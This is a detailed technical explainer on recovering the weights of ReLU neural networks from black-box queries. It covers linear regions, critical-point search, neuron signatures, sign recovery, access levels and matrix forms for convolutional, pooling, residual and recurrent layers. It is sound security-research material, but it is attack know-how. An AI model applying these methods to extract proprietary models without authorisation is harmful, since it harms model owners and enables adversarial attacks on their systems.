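# Splitting Neural Networks into Linear Regions to Recover Their Weights from Queries

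## What is a linear region, and what does an extraction attack want with it?

Model extraction is copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without being able to look inside it. This concerns owners because a trained model is expensive to make, and because an attacker with a good copy can freely search it for inputs that fool the original. Most extraction attacks train a second model to imitate the first. A smaller line of research tries to recover the network's actual weights, using methods borrowed from codebreaking. It relies on the fact that many neural networks are exactly linear within regions of their input space, and that the boundaries between these regions carry information about individual components of the network.

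A neural network is a function built from many simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the products and a fixed number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Neurons that read the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The layers before the last are called hidden layers, and the last layer usually has no ReLU. Training sets the weights and biases, together called the network's parameters, which stay fixed afterward. The attacker tries to recover these parameters.

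### Two neurons and four regions

Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one hidden layer of two neurons, and one output f:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

f = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1

h₁ has weights (1, 2) and bias −2, and h₂ has weights (3, −1) and bias 0. A neuron is active at an input if its sum is positive there and inactive if the sum is negative. The activation pattern is the list of which neurons are active and which are inactive.

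ReLU is the only nonlinear part of this network, and it becomes linear once the pattern is fixed, because an active ReLU returns its input unchanged and an inactive one returns zero. With both neurons active, f is 2(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − (3x₁ − x₂) + 1, which simplifies to −x₁ + 5x₂ − 3. The other three patterns work the same way. The last column of the table gives the gradient, which is the slope of f along each input.

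| h₁ | h₂ | f in this region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 3 | (−1, 5) |
| active | inactive | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 | (2, 4) |
| inactive | active | −3x₁ + x₂ + 1 | (−3, 1) |
| inactive | inactive | 1 | (0, 0) |

Each row describes a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes a single affine map (a matrix product plus a constant). The formula in the row is the region's local affine map. The lines x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 and x₂ = 3x₁ cross at (2/7, 6/7) and divide the plane into four wedges, which are the regions.

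This also holds for deeper networks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write the ReLUs of each layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Near a given input, a network with two hidden layers then computes W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃, where the W's hold the weights and the b's the biases. This expands to Γx + β, with Γ = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Because a product of matrices is a matrix, a network of any depth reduces to one matrix and one constant until some neuron changes state, which changes one of the D's.

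*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use, some based on the activation pattern and others on the function alone. All six give four regions for the two-neuron network. But the same paper has a six-neuron network with seven activation patterns and only three distinct affine maps on full-sized regions. Only the function matters to an attacker, because queries can't detect a neuron that changes state without altering the output.

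### Crossing a boundary

The attacker learns little from inside one region. The gradient (−1, 5) is the sum of both neurons' contributions, and infinitely many other pairs of neurons would give the same sum. In a deep network, Γ is even less informative because it combines the weights of every layer.

h₁ switches on at the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. Crossing this line changes the gradient from (−3, 1) to (−1, 5) if h₂ is active, and from (0, 0) to (2, 4) if h₂ is inactive. The change is (2, 4) in both cases because h₂ contributes the same amount on both sides of the line, which cancels when the gradients are subtracted. This change is h₁'s weights (1, 2) multiplied by 2, the weight with which h₁ enters the output. An extraction attack uses linear regions because the difference between the gradients of two neighbouring regions isolates one neuron.

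*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) builds an algorithm on this step for networks with one hidden layer. If a network has several outputs, each one gives the attacker the same information about the neuron's weights. Suppose the example had a second output in which h₁ carried weight −1. Its gradient would change by (−1, −2) at the same line, again a multiple of (1, 2). *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a matrix of changes with rank one. Every row is the neuron's weights at a different scale, and the scales show how the neuron feeds the outputs. For a neuron deeper in the network, the change shows its weights only after the earlier layers have mixed them, so these attacks start at the first layer and work inwards.

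The surface between two regions is a boundary, and an input that lies on one is a critical point. The point (2, 0) is a critical point of h₁, and five queries are enough to measure how the slope of f changes there. The value of f at the point is −5. A step of 0.1 to the right gives −5.1 and a step of 0.1 to the left gives −4.7, so the slope along x₁ is −1 on the right and −3 on the left. Steps of 0.1 up and down give −4.5 and −5.1, so the slope along x₂ is 5 above and 1 below. The slopes differ by 2 along x₁ and 4 along x₂, which is the same ratio as h₁'s weights, (1, 2). Since h₁'s sum must be zero at (2, 0), its bias with those weights is −2.

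The attacker now has (2, 4) but does not know whether the true weights are (1, 2), (20, 40) or (−1, −2). A neuron's weights known up to one unknown multiplying factor are its signature. The attacker doesn't need to know the size of the factor, but does need its sign. The expression −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 is zero on exactly the same line as the original, so a neuron with its sign reversed has the same boundary but is active on the wrong side of it. If the copy uses that neuron, both of its neurons are off in the region where the true network computes 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, so the copy is flat there whatever output weights the attacker picks. Finding out whether the factor is positive or negative is called sign recovery, and for years it was the step that took the most computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations of signs, and before *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*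 (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023), the general method was to try them.

### Which copy is good enough

The size of the factor is harmless because the output weight can cancel it. If we multiply h₁'s weights and bias by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, h₁ contributes 0.2 × ReLU(10x₁ + 20x₂ − 20) to the output. This equals the original 2 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) at every input, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. An attacker who writes h₁ down as ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) with output weight 1 gets the same contribution too. Swapping h₁ and h₂, along with their output weights, also leaves the network's output unchanged. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list a few more such changes, like merging two identical neurons or deleting one that the next layer multiplies by zero. An attacker can't distinguish these versions with any number of queries. In *High Accuracy and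 High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) therefore reject recovery of the exact original weights as a goal and ask for a functionally equivalent copy, one that gives the same output on every input.

Some neurons are active on almost every input (always-on) or almost none (always-off), so a search may never find their boundaries. This does little harm because an always-on neuron behaves like a linear term that the next layer can absorb, and an always-off neuron contributes almost nothing. In the networks of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, always-on neurons appeared only right after random initialisation, but some always-off neurons remained after training.

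Computers round, so perfect equality is too much to ask, and Carlini and colleagues use a version with two tolerances. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The outputs of an (ε, δ)-equivalent copy differ from the original's by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs in S. If the attacker gets h₁'s bias slightly wrong, say −2.001, the copy is off by at most 0.002 anywhere, so it is (0.002, 0)-equivalent on the whole plane. If the attacker instead gets a weight wrong, say 1.001 in place of 1, the gap grows with x₁ without limit on the plane but stays within 0.002 on the unit square. Whether a copy counts as equivalent therefore depends on S. Carlini and colleagues took S to be the cube in which every input lies between 0 and 1. For a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to read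 handwritten digits, they needed roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and the worst error on any input was about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Fidelity is a looser measure, the share of inputs on which the copy predicts the same label as the original. If the example is used as a classifier that answers "yes" when f is positive and "no" otherwise, a copy that computes 10f has perfect fidelity even though its numerical outputs are off by a factor of ten. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, make the same point for many classes, where adding the same function to every class score does not change any label. They therefore define functional equivalence for attackers who see only labels as label agreement under a stated distribution of inputs.

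Both measures also apply to a look-alike, a model trained on the original's answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this a substitute model in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, and it can do the original's job very well. Jagielski and colleagues tested how closely one can match the original on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, under conditions generous to the attacker, who knew the details of the victim's training. The two models agreed on 93.4% of the test pictures when their training used different random choices, and on 93.7% when every random seed matched.

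A better training method in the same paper reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers after only 4,000 queries, so the earlier figure is not a universal ceiling. The results on uniformly random inputs matter more. There, the Fashion-MNIST models agreed just 60% of the time with different seeds and 66% with the same seeds. Training makes a look-alike match the original model on inputs similar to the training data but does little to make it match elsewhere, whereas correctly recovered weights match the original on every input.

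Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Extraction meets Distillation* and stress that matching predictions do not show that anyone has found the weights. An attacker who only wants a working classifier has little reason to recover signatures.

### What comes back from a query

The difficulty of an extraction attack depends on which outputs the attacker can see. Jagielski and colleagues define five levels of access, which later papers have largely kept: the most likely label alone, that label with its score, the top few labels with their scores, the scores of all labels, and the raw outputs (logits) from which a classifier computes its scores.

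The five-query calculation at (2, 0) assumed that the attacker sees the network's raw outputs, which is the easiest case. Published attacks usually make other generous assumptions too. In the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues, the attacker knows the architecture (the number of layers and their widths), can submit any real numbers as input, and reads outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Commercial services seldom offer attackers conditions close to these.

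An attacker can still exploit linear regions when a classifier returns probability scores instead of raw outputs. The classifier normally computes these scores by exponentiating its raw outputs and dividing each result by the total. The difference between the logarithms of two scores is therefore the difference between two raw outputs, which is again linear in pieces. Rounding and missing scores make this harder, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, adapted an attack on raw outputs to work with the top few scores.

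With hard-label access, a query returns only the predicted class, so the attacker can no longer measure slopes. In the yes/no version of the example, an attacker who crosses h₁'s boundary at (2, 0) gets the answer "no" before, at and after the crossing. The attacker can only detect changes in the answer, which happen where f = 0. This border between the two answers follows the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 1 where h₁ is inactive and the line −x₁ + 5x₂ = 3 where h₁ is active. It bends where the two lines meet, at (4/7, 5/7), which is on h₁'s boundary. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, call such a place a dual point because it lies on both a boundary between regions and the border between two labels. The boundary of h₂ has no dual points because f is at least 1 everywhere along it, so the answer there is always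 "yes".

Two kinds of access fall outside the list. Milli and colleagues let the attacker read gradients directly, because some services publish them to explain decisions; a single gradient reveals a purely linear model completely. With physical access to the device, an attacker can also measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions while it computes. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that uses a microcontroller's emissions to read the states of individual ReLUs, which no ordinary query returns.

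### From Baum's queries to block ciphers

The idea of learning a network by querying it predates ReLU's popularity by a couple of decades. Eric Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) dealt with threshold neurons, which output one of two values depending on which side of a line (or, with more inputs, a hyperplane) the input falls. Fitting even a tiny network of these neurons to a fixed set of examples is computationally intractable in the worst case. Baum proved that a learner who can choose the inputs avoids this problem for networks with up to four hidden neurons. Baum and Lang then tried the method on random networks with 200 hidden neurons in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, and found at least 197 of the neurons in each of five trials.

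Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h neurons using on the order of h log h gradient queries, however many inputs the network has. Jagielski and colleagues removed the need for gradients by estimating slopes from ordinary outputs. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks, under conditions on how the boundaries meet, but their experiments reached only the second layer. At the Crypto conference in 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov argued that recovering a network's weights from queries is a cryptanalysis problem.

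They compare ReLU networks to block ciphers, which are widely used in modern encryption. A block cipher passes a message through many rounds, each of which mixes the data linearly and then applies a small non-linear table called the S-box. The tables are public and the key is secret. A ReLU network similarly alternates linear layers with ReLUs, which are public, while its weights are secret. Sending chosen inputs to a network and reading the outputs corresponds to a chosen-plaintext attack, and stripping off one recovered layer at a time corresponds to attacking a cipher round by round. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand these attacks. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand them, so they argue it would be very surprising if neural networks did.

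This is only a suggestive argument that networks are breakable, but it has been a useful source of methods, and nearly all later attacks on ReLU networks use its vocabulary.

The same paper explains where the comparison fails. Distinguishing a cipher's output from random noise can count as breaking the cipher, but an extraction attack must recover actual parameters. A network also reduces a large input to a few numbers, while a block cipher loses no information. The difference that causes the most trouble in practice is that ciphers work on exact finite values and networks on rounded real numbers. An error of about one part in a million in the first layer grew a hundredfold by the second and could prevent recovery of the third. Refining the estimates between layers overcame this problem. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) add in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that, for attacks that use physical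 measurements, rounding makes different guesses at a weight look identical, and the data passing through a network varies less with depth, whereas a cipher would keep it looking random. They also found that an approximate copy is far easier to get than the exact weights.

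## Which layers are linear in pieces, and how are they rewritten as matrices?

Every layer in the previous section was fully connected, meaning that each neuron takes every input. Image classifiers also use convolution, pooling and normalisation, and many have connections that skip layers. An attacker can write each of these as a matrix if it is linear or linear in pieces. Here, a linear component applies the same matrix and adds the same constant for all inputs, while one that is linear in pieces has a different matrix and constant in each region. A composition of piecewise linear functions is also piecewise linear, and *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) relies on this fact to count regions.

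### Convolution

A convolutional layer has a small grid of weights called a kernel. It multiplies the kernel by one patch of the image, adds up the products and a bias, and repeats this with the same kernel at every position. Take a 4×4 image and a 3×3 kernel whose weights, read row by row, are a to i. The kernel fits in four positions, so the layer has four outputs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, write the image as a list of 16 numbers, one row after another. The layer is then a 4×16 matrix:

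```
a b c 0   d e f 0   g h i 0   0 0 0 0
0 a b c   0 d e f   0 g h i   0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0   a b c 0   d e f 0   g h i 0
0 0 0 0   0 a b c   0 d e f   0 g h i
```

Each row holds the weights of one neuron, which applies the kernel at one position, and the zeros are its weights for pixels outside its patch. The matrix has 36 non-zero entries but only 9 distinct weights, and all four neurons share a bias. A fully connected layer of the same shape would have 64 independent weights and four biases.

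This is only a change of notation, so what the previous section said about neurons, boundaries and signatures holds for every row. The repetition helps the attacker, since one complete row gives the kernel and therefore all the other rows, and it helps more as the image gets larger. LeNet-5 is a classic network for reading handwritten digits, and the version that Chen and colleagues attack starts by applying six 5×5 kernels to a 32×32 image. This gives 4,704 neurons and a matrix of 4.8 million entries, with only 150 distinct weights.

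The usual variations are easy to write as matrices. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so each row gets three blocks of weights instead of one. A layer that moves its kernel two pixels at a time has fewer rows. Zero padding is more awkward. Many layers surround the image with zeros to make the output as large as the input, and the attacker cannot vary those zeros, so Chen and colleagues delete the corresponding columns. For a 3×3 image and a 3×3 kernel, this leaves a 9×9 matrix in which only the row for the centre pixel has all nine weights, while the row for each corner pixel has four. A signature from a corner therefore contains only part of the kernel, and the attacker has to recognise it as incomplete.

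*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sparse matrix and recovers networks with average pooling from predicted labels alone. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had earlier written that their attack on fully connected networks would work on convolutional ones without modification. This is true for convolution but not for max pooling, which most convolutional networks also use.

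Writing layers as matrices doesn't make a large network practical to attack. Qaiss and colleagues argue that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic and have only worked on fairly small or simple networks, mostly ones whose layers get narrower. They rule out the attacks for their own convolutional models, which are larger, widen from layer to layer and compute in 16 bits. Chen and colleagues recovered LeNet-5's first layer, which turns 1,024 inputs into 4,704 neurons, so size and precision are stronger objections than widening.

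### Average pooling and batch normalisation

Pooling shrinks a grid of neuron outputs by replacing each small window with one number, which in average pooling is the window's mean. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes average pooling as a matrix with one row per window, where a p×p window has the entry 1/p² at each of its positions and zero everywhere else. With 2×2 windows on a 4×4 grid, each of the four rows has four entries of 1/4. The matrix is the same for every input and contains no secret weights. In this example, if the next layer gives a pooled value the weight w, that is equivalent to giving each of the four neurons in the window the weight w/4.

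Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's sum z to keep training stable. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so the result for one image depends on the others. At inference, when the trained network answers queries, it uses stored constants instead:

z′ = g(z − m)/√(v + c) + s

Here m and v are the stored mean and variance, g and s are a learned scale and shift, and c is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Substituting z = w·x + b gives an ordinary neuron with a new weight vector and bias:

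w′ = g·w/√(v + c)

b′ = g·(b − m)/√(v + c) + s

Suppose h₁ from the earlier example, with weights (1, 2) and bias −2, had a normalisation step with g = 3, m = 1, √(v + c) = 2 and s = 0.5. The merged neuron has weights (1.5, 3) and bias −4. Its boundary is where the merged sum is zero, so an attacker finds the merged neuron. Queries can't separate the original weights from the normalisation constants, but a functionally equivalent copy doesn't need them separated. In a convolutional layer, all rows from one kernel share the same four constants, so the matrix keeps its repeated pattern. The attack in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* relies on this merging, which works for any linear step between a layer's weights and its activation function. A normalisation step placed after the ReLU merges into the next layer instead.

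Dropout, which switches off random neurons, needs no matrix at all. It operates only during training.

### ReLU and max pooling

ReLU becomes the diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros from the previous section. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each window. Chen and colleagues write it as a selection matrix P with one row per window. Each row has a single 1, in the column of the neuron with the largest value in that window.

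They work through an example with a 5×5 image, a 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no bias. The sixteen neurons form a 4×4 grid, which max pooling divides into four 2×2 windows. For their image, the neurons have these sums:

| Window | Sums of its four neurons | Value that max pooling keeps |
|---|---|---|
| top left | −8, −5, −5, 10 | 10 |
| top right | 2, −5, 13, 4 | 13 |
| bottom left | 1, 14, −9, 12 | 14 |
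| bottom right | 24, 7, 10, −2 | 24 |

Six sums are negative, so D has ten ones and six zeros on its diagonal. For this image, max pooling keeps the four values in the middle of the grid, so P is a 4×16 matrix with its ones in columns 6, 7, 10 and 11. If A is the convolution matrix, the product PDA consists of rows 6, 7, 10 and 11 of A. Convolution, ReLU and pooling together therefore act on this image as a 4×25 matrix with 16 non-zero entries.

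P changes with the input, as D does. The two largest values in a window are closest in the bottom-left one, where they are 14 and 12. The middle pixel of the image's bottom row contributes to the 12 with weight 4 and does not affect the 14. Raising that pixel from 2 to 2.5 produces a tie, and raising it further moves the 1 in P's third row to the other neuron. The pooled value's slope with respect to the pixel then jumps from 0 to 4. The tie is therefore a boundary between two linear regions, even though no ReLU has changed state. Max pooling also hides many of the boundaries that ReLUs would otherwise produce, so it needed its own attack.

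At an exact tie, or in a window where every neuron is inactive, more than one choice of P gives the same output, and any of them can be used. Because different choices can give the same map, this layer has fewer maps than combinations of D and P. Each of the four pooled values is either zero or one of four neurons' sums, so there are at most 5⁴ = 625 different affine maps, compared with 2¹⁶ × 4⁴ (about 17 million) combinations for sixteen ReLUs and four windows.

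### Collapsing a whole network

The matrices now combine as they did for fully connected layers. The first round of convolution, ReLU and pooling computes

y₁ = P₁D₁(A₁x + b₁)

and the second computes

y₂ = P₂D₂(A₂y₁ + b₂) = P₂D₂A₂P₁D₁A₁x + P₂D₂A₂P₁D₁b₁ + P₂D₂b₂.

Inside one linear region every D and P is constant, so the last two terms are just a constant vector. After m rounds, the convolutional part of the network is Γ₁x + β₁, with

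Γ₁ = PₘDₘAₘ … P₂D₂A₂P₁D₁A₁.

The fully connected layers that follow collapse in the same way into Γ₂y + β₂. Chen and colleagues put the two together:

f(x) = Γ₂Γ₁x + Γ₂β₁ + β₂

A small step Δ that stays inside the region changes the output by exactly Γ₂Γ₁Δ. The A's and b's already include batch normalisation, and P is constant in a round with average pooling.

### Residual connections

Many deeper image networks, beginning with the ResNet family, have residual or skip connections, which carry a layer's output past one or more layers and add it back in further on. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) has a general formula, in which the later layer receives W times the previous layer's output plus S times an earlier layer's output. In the simplest case S is the identity matrix I, which passes values through unchanged. A block of two layers with such a bypass computes

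y = ReLU(x + A₂ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂),

and inside one region this becomes

y = D₂((I + A₂D₁A₁)x + A₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

A network with skip connections is still linear in pieces, but the product of matrices becomes a sum over routes through the network. If M₁ and M₂ are the matrices for the weighted branches of two successive blocks, and we leave out the ReLUs after the additions, the two blocks together have the matrix (I + M₂)(I + M₁) = I + M₁ + M₂ + M₂M₁. Each of the four terms is one route, and the route for I passes through neither block's weights.

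Part of the attack should still work with the bypass. When an input crosses the boundary of a neuron inside the block, the bypass contributes equally on both sides and cancels from the difference in gradients, just as the other neurons do. Recovery is harder for a neuron at the addition, because it receives the block's input both directly and through the first layer. Its boundary shows a mixture of the two, which the attacker has to separate. The attacker also has less freedom to rescale neurons. In a plain chain, the next layer can compensate for any positive factor, but the bypass has a fixed weight of one, so the attacker must rescale all the blocks it joins consistently or give the bypass its own weights.

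As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a recovery of a residual convolutional network's weights from queries. Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that the network has no skip connections, Liu and colleagues define a convolutional network as a plain chain of layers, and Chen and colleagues leave complex architectures to future work. The comparison of attacks in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* includes ResNet-34, a residual network, but the attack listed for it uses fault injection, which physically disturbs the computer's memory to learn some bits of the weights, and then estimates the rest through training. *PEEL the Layers and Find Yourself* (2025) shows that skip connections make residual networks easier to invert, but it reconstructs the input data rather than the weights.

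It seems possible to close this gap. The divide-and-conquer attack already treats an always-on neuron as a weighted skip connection and solves one set of linear equations for the skipped and ordinary weights together. However, it uses electromagnetic measurements to help do this, and nobody has shown that queries alone are enough.

### Recurrent and graph networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step:

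hₜ = ReLU(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

This is one layer repeated in time. Starting from h₀ = 0, two steps give

h₂ = D₂(Wx₂ + UD₁(Wx₁ + b) + b),

which is linear in pieces in x₁ and x₂ together. A sequence of 1,000 items would seem to need a network 1,000 layers deep, far beyond any published extraction. Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, avoid this by choosing inputs that make the recurrent network equivalent to ordinary networks whose depth depends only on the number of recurrent layers. The length of the sequence drops out.

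Reusing the same weights causes a different problem. An ordinary attack recovers each layer's neurons in an arbitrary order and at an arbitrary positive scale, but U both takes the hidden state as input and produces the next one. If the attacker scales neuron i by cᵢ, the entry Uᵢⱼ has to become cᵢUᵢⱼ/cⱼ, and U's rows and columns have to list the neurons in the same order. A mismatch would corrupt the state a little more at every step. Wei and colleagues add an alignment step that makes the order and scales consistent. They also add techniques for stacked layers, where the equivalent network has branches that interfere with sign recovery. They extracted five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, both from raw outputs and from labels. In another experiment with raw outputs, they extended the sequence from 20 items to 1,024 without changing the target's parameters.

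Their method is for recurrent networks with ReLU. The widely used LSTM design multiplies smooth gates together, so it is not linear in pieces.

Graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite each other, can also fit the scheme. Many of them average over each item's neighbours, and for a given graph this averaging is multiplication by a fixed matrix, much like average pooling. *Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attacked networks of up to 10,660 parameters on a citation graph. The attack used about 49 million queries, and the resulting copy matched every predicted label on the 8,171 items evaluated.

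### Components that are neither

Three common components of transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no exact matrix form in any region. One is softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. For two raw outputs that differ by t, the larger one's probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a curve with no straight segment. This matters little at the end of a classifier, because taking logarithms undoes softmax. Inside a transformer, more layers follow softmax, so the attacker can't undo it by taking logarithms of the network's output.

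RMS normalisation is not linear in pieces, so no affine map describes it on any region. Batch normalisation divides by a stored constant, but RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square of the current values. Multiplying the input by a positive number therefore leaves the output unchanged, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) give the same output. An affine map with this property throughout a region would have to be constant there. RMS normalisation is not constant on any region, because its output changes with the direction of the input. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give different outputs.

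GELU is an activation function that multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below x. Its graph looks like ReLU's with the corner rounded off, so the slope changes gradually and there is no critical point to find. Canales-Martínez and colleagues exclude smooth activations from their attack for this reason. However, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smoothness is not an effective protection.

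| Component | Type | Matrix form |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layer | linear | full weight matrix and bias |
| Convolution | linear | sparse matrix with repeated weights |
| Average pooling | linear | fixed matrix with entries 1/p² |
| Batch normalisation at inference | linear | none of its own; merges into the adjacent layer |
| ReLU | linear in pieces | diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that depends on the input |
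| Max pooling | linear in pieces | selection matrix that depends on the input |
| Residual connection around ReLU layers | linear in pieces | identity matrix added to the matrix of the bypassed layers |
| Recurrent layer with ReLU | linear in pieces | the same two weight matrices at every step |
| Softmax, RMS normalisation, GELU | neither | no exact form |

### Where to cut

The attacker splits the network into pieces that each contain one unknown matrix by cutting after each non-linearity, merging the linear layers between cuts, and treating layers without parameters as known maps.

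Queries could not recover the weights of smaller pieces. If two general linear layers A₁ and A₂ follow each other directly, the network applies only their product A₂A₁. For any invertible matrix M, the layers MA₁ and A₂M⁻¹ have the same product, so infinitely many pairs give the same answer to every query. A larger piece would contain a ReLU, so no single matrix could represent it.

A network might apply convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, average pooling, a second convolution, ReLU, max pooling and finally a fully connected output layer. Only three pieces are unknown: the first convolution with its normalisation, the second convolution, and the output layer. It is easier to keep average pooling separate from the second convolution, because merging them would, with non-overlapping 2×2 windows, make the matrix four times as wide and repeat every weight four times. Once the attacker knows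 the first convolution, they can compute the pooling layer's input and therefore its output, as *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* explains for MobileNetv1, a compact image classifier.

Max pooling has no parameters either, but its selection matrix depends on the values from earlier layers, whereas the average-pooling matrix is fixed. The attacker can fill in the selection matrix only after recovering the convolution before it, and has to recover that convolution even though max pooling passes on only some of its outputs.

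## How do queries find a boundary and isolate one layer?

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues published a method that recovers fully connected ReLU networks with raw outputs one layer at a time. The attacker searches for critical points, computes a signature from the bend in the output at each one, finds the signs, and then repeats this for the next layer.

### Many regions, few boundaries

The attack would be hopeless if it had to visit every linear region. In the usual shorthand, a 784-128-1 network has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron's boundary is a hyperplane. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, pointed out that counting the regions of such a network is an old problem in geometry, namely how many pieces a set of hyperplanes cuts space into. Zaslavsky had solved it in 1975. With m hyperplanes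 in n dimensions, the number of pieces is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. Hyperplanes in random positions reach this maximum. Two lines in a plane give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, as in the two-neuron example. Three lines give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, one fewer than the eight conceivable activation patterns.

If a network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, the sum is 2ᵐ, so every activation pattern occurs somewhere. A 784-128-1 network can therefore have 2¹²⁸ regions, about 3 × 10³⁸. But it has only 128 boundaries, each fixed by 784 weights and a bias, and an attacker who knows them can compute the activation pattern at any input. Carlini and colleagues needed three million queries (about 2²¹·⁵) for this network, or roughly 30 per parameter.

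Depth makes the possible number of regions grow much faster. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this growth as folding. A layer can map several separate parts of its input space to the same outputs, so whatever the next layer does to one part, it does to all of them. In their construction, three layers of four neurons with a single input can produce at least 64 regions, while one layer of twelve neurons with the same input can produce at most 13. No ReLU network with N neurons can have more than 2ᴺ regions.

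Real networks stay far below these maximums. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, under mild conditions on the random weights and biases, the average number of patterns in a given volume has an upper limit that depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on depth. They also counted regions during the training of a network with three layers of 32 neurons, and found that a straight line through the input space crossed about 96 regions, one per neuron. The count rose only slightly when the network had to memorise random labels. This helps an attacker who searches along lines, because the number of crossings grows with the number of neurons and not exponentially with depth.

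Hanin and Rolnick show that in deep networks, a first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, while a deeper neuron's boundary bends where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The deeper neuron's boundary is flat between bends, so an attacker can treat it as a hyperplane over short distances.

### Searching along a line

To find a critical point, the attacker picks two inputs and studies the output on the straight line between them. Along this line the output is made of straight segments, with a corner wherever the line crosses a boundary. If there is exactly one corner, the attacker can locate it by measuring the output and its slope at both ends, extending the two segments, and calculating where they meet. They then use one more query to check that the network has the predicted output there. Earlier attacks instead halved the interval repeatedly, which takes about one query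 for each binary digit of precision.

If the check fails, the line has crossed more than one boundary, so the attacker halves the interval and tries each half. Carlini and colleagues noted that the check can pass by accident when there are several corners, although they considered this very rare in practice. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also required that the predicted point lie inside the interval and that the slopes just to its left and right differ.

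The two-neuron example needs both conditions. Its output is f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + 1. Suppose the attacker keeps x₂ at 1 and searches from x₁ = −1 to x₁ = 2.

| Interval of x₁ | Slopes at the two ends | Where the extended segments meet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0 and −1 | x₁ = 1, at height 1 | f is 1 there, but the slope does not change; halve |
| −1 to 0.5 | 0 and −1 | x₁ = 1 | outside the interval; halve |
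| −1 to −0.25 | 0 and 0 | same line | no boundary |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | 0 and −1 | x₁ = 1 | outside the interval; halve |
| −0.25 to 0.125 | 0 and 2 | x₁ = 0, at height 1 | critical point (0, 1) |
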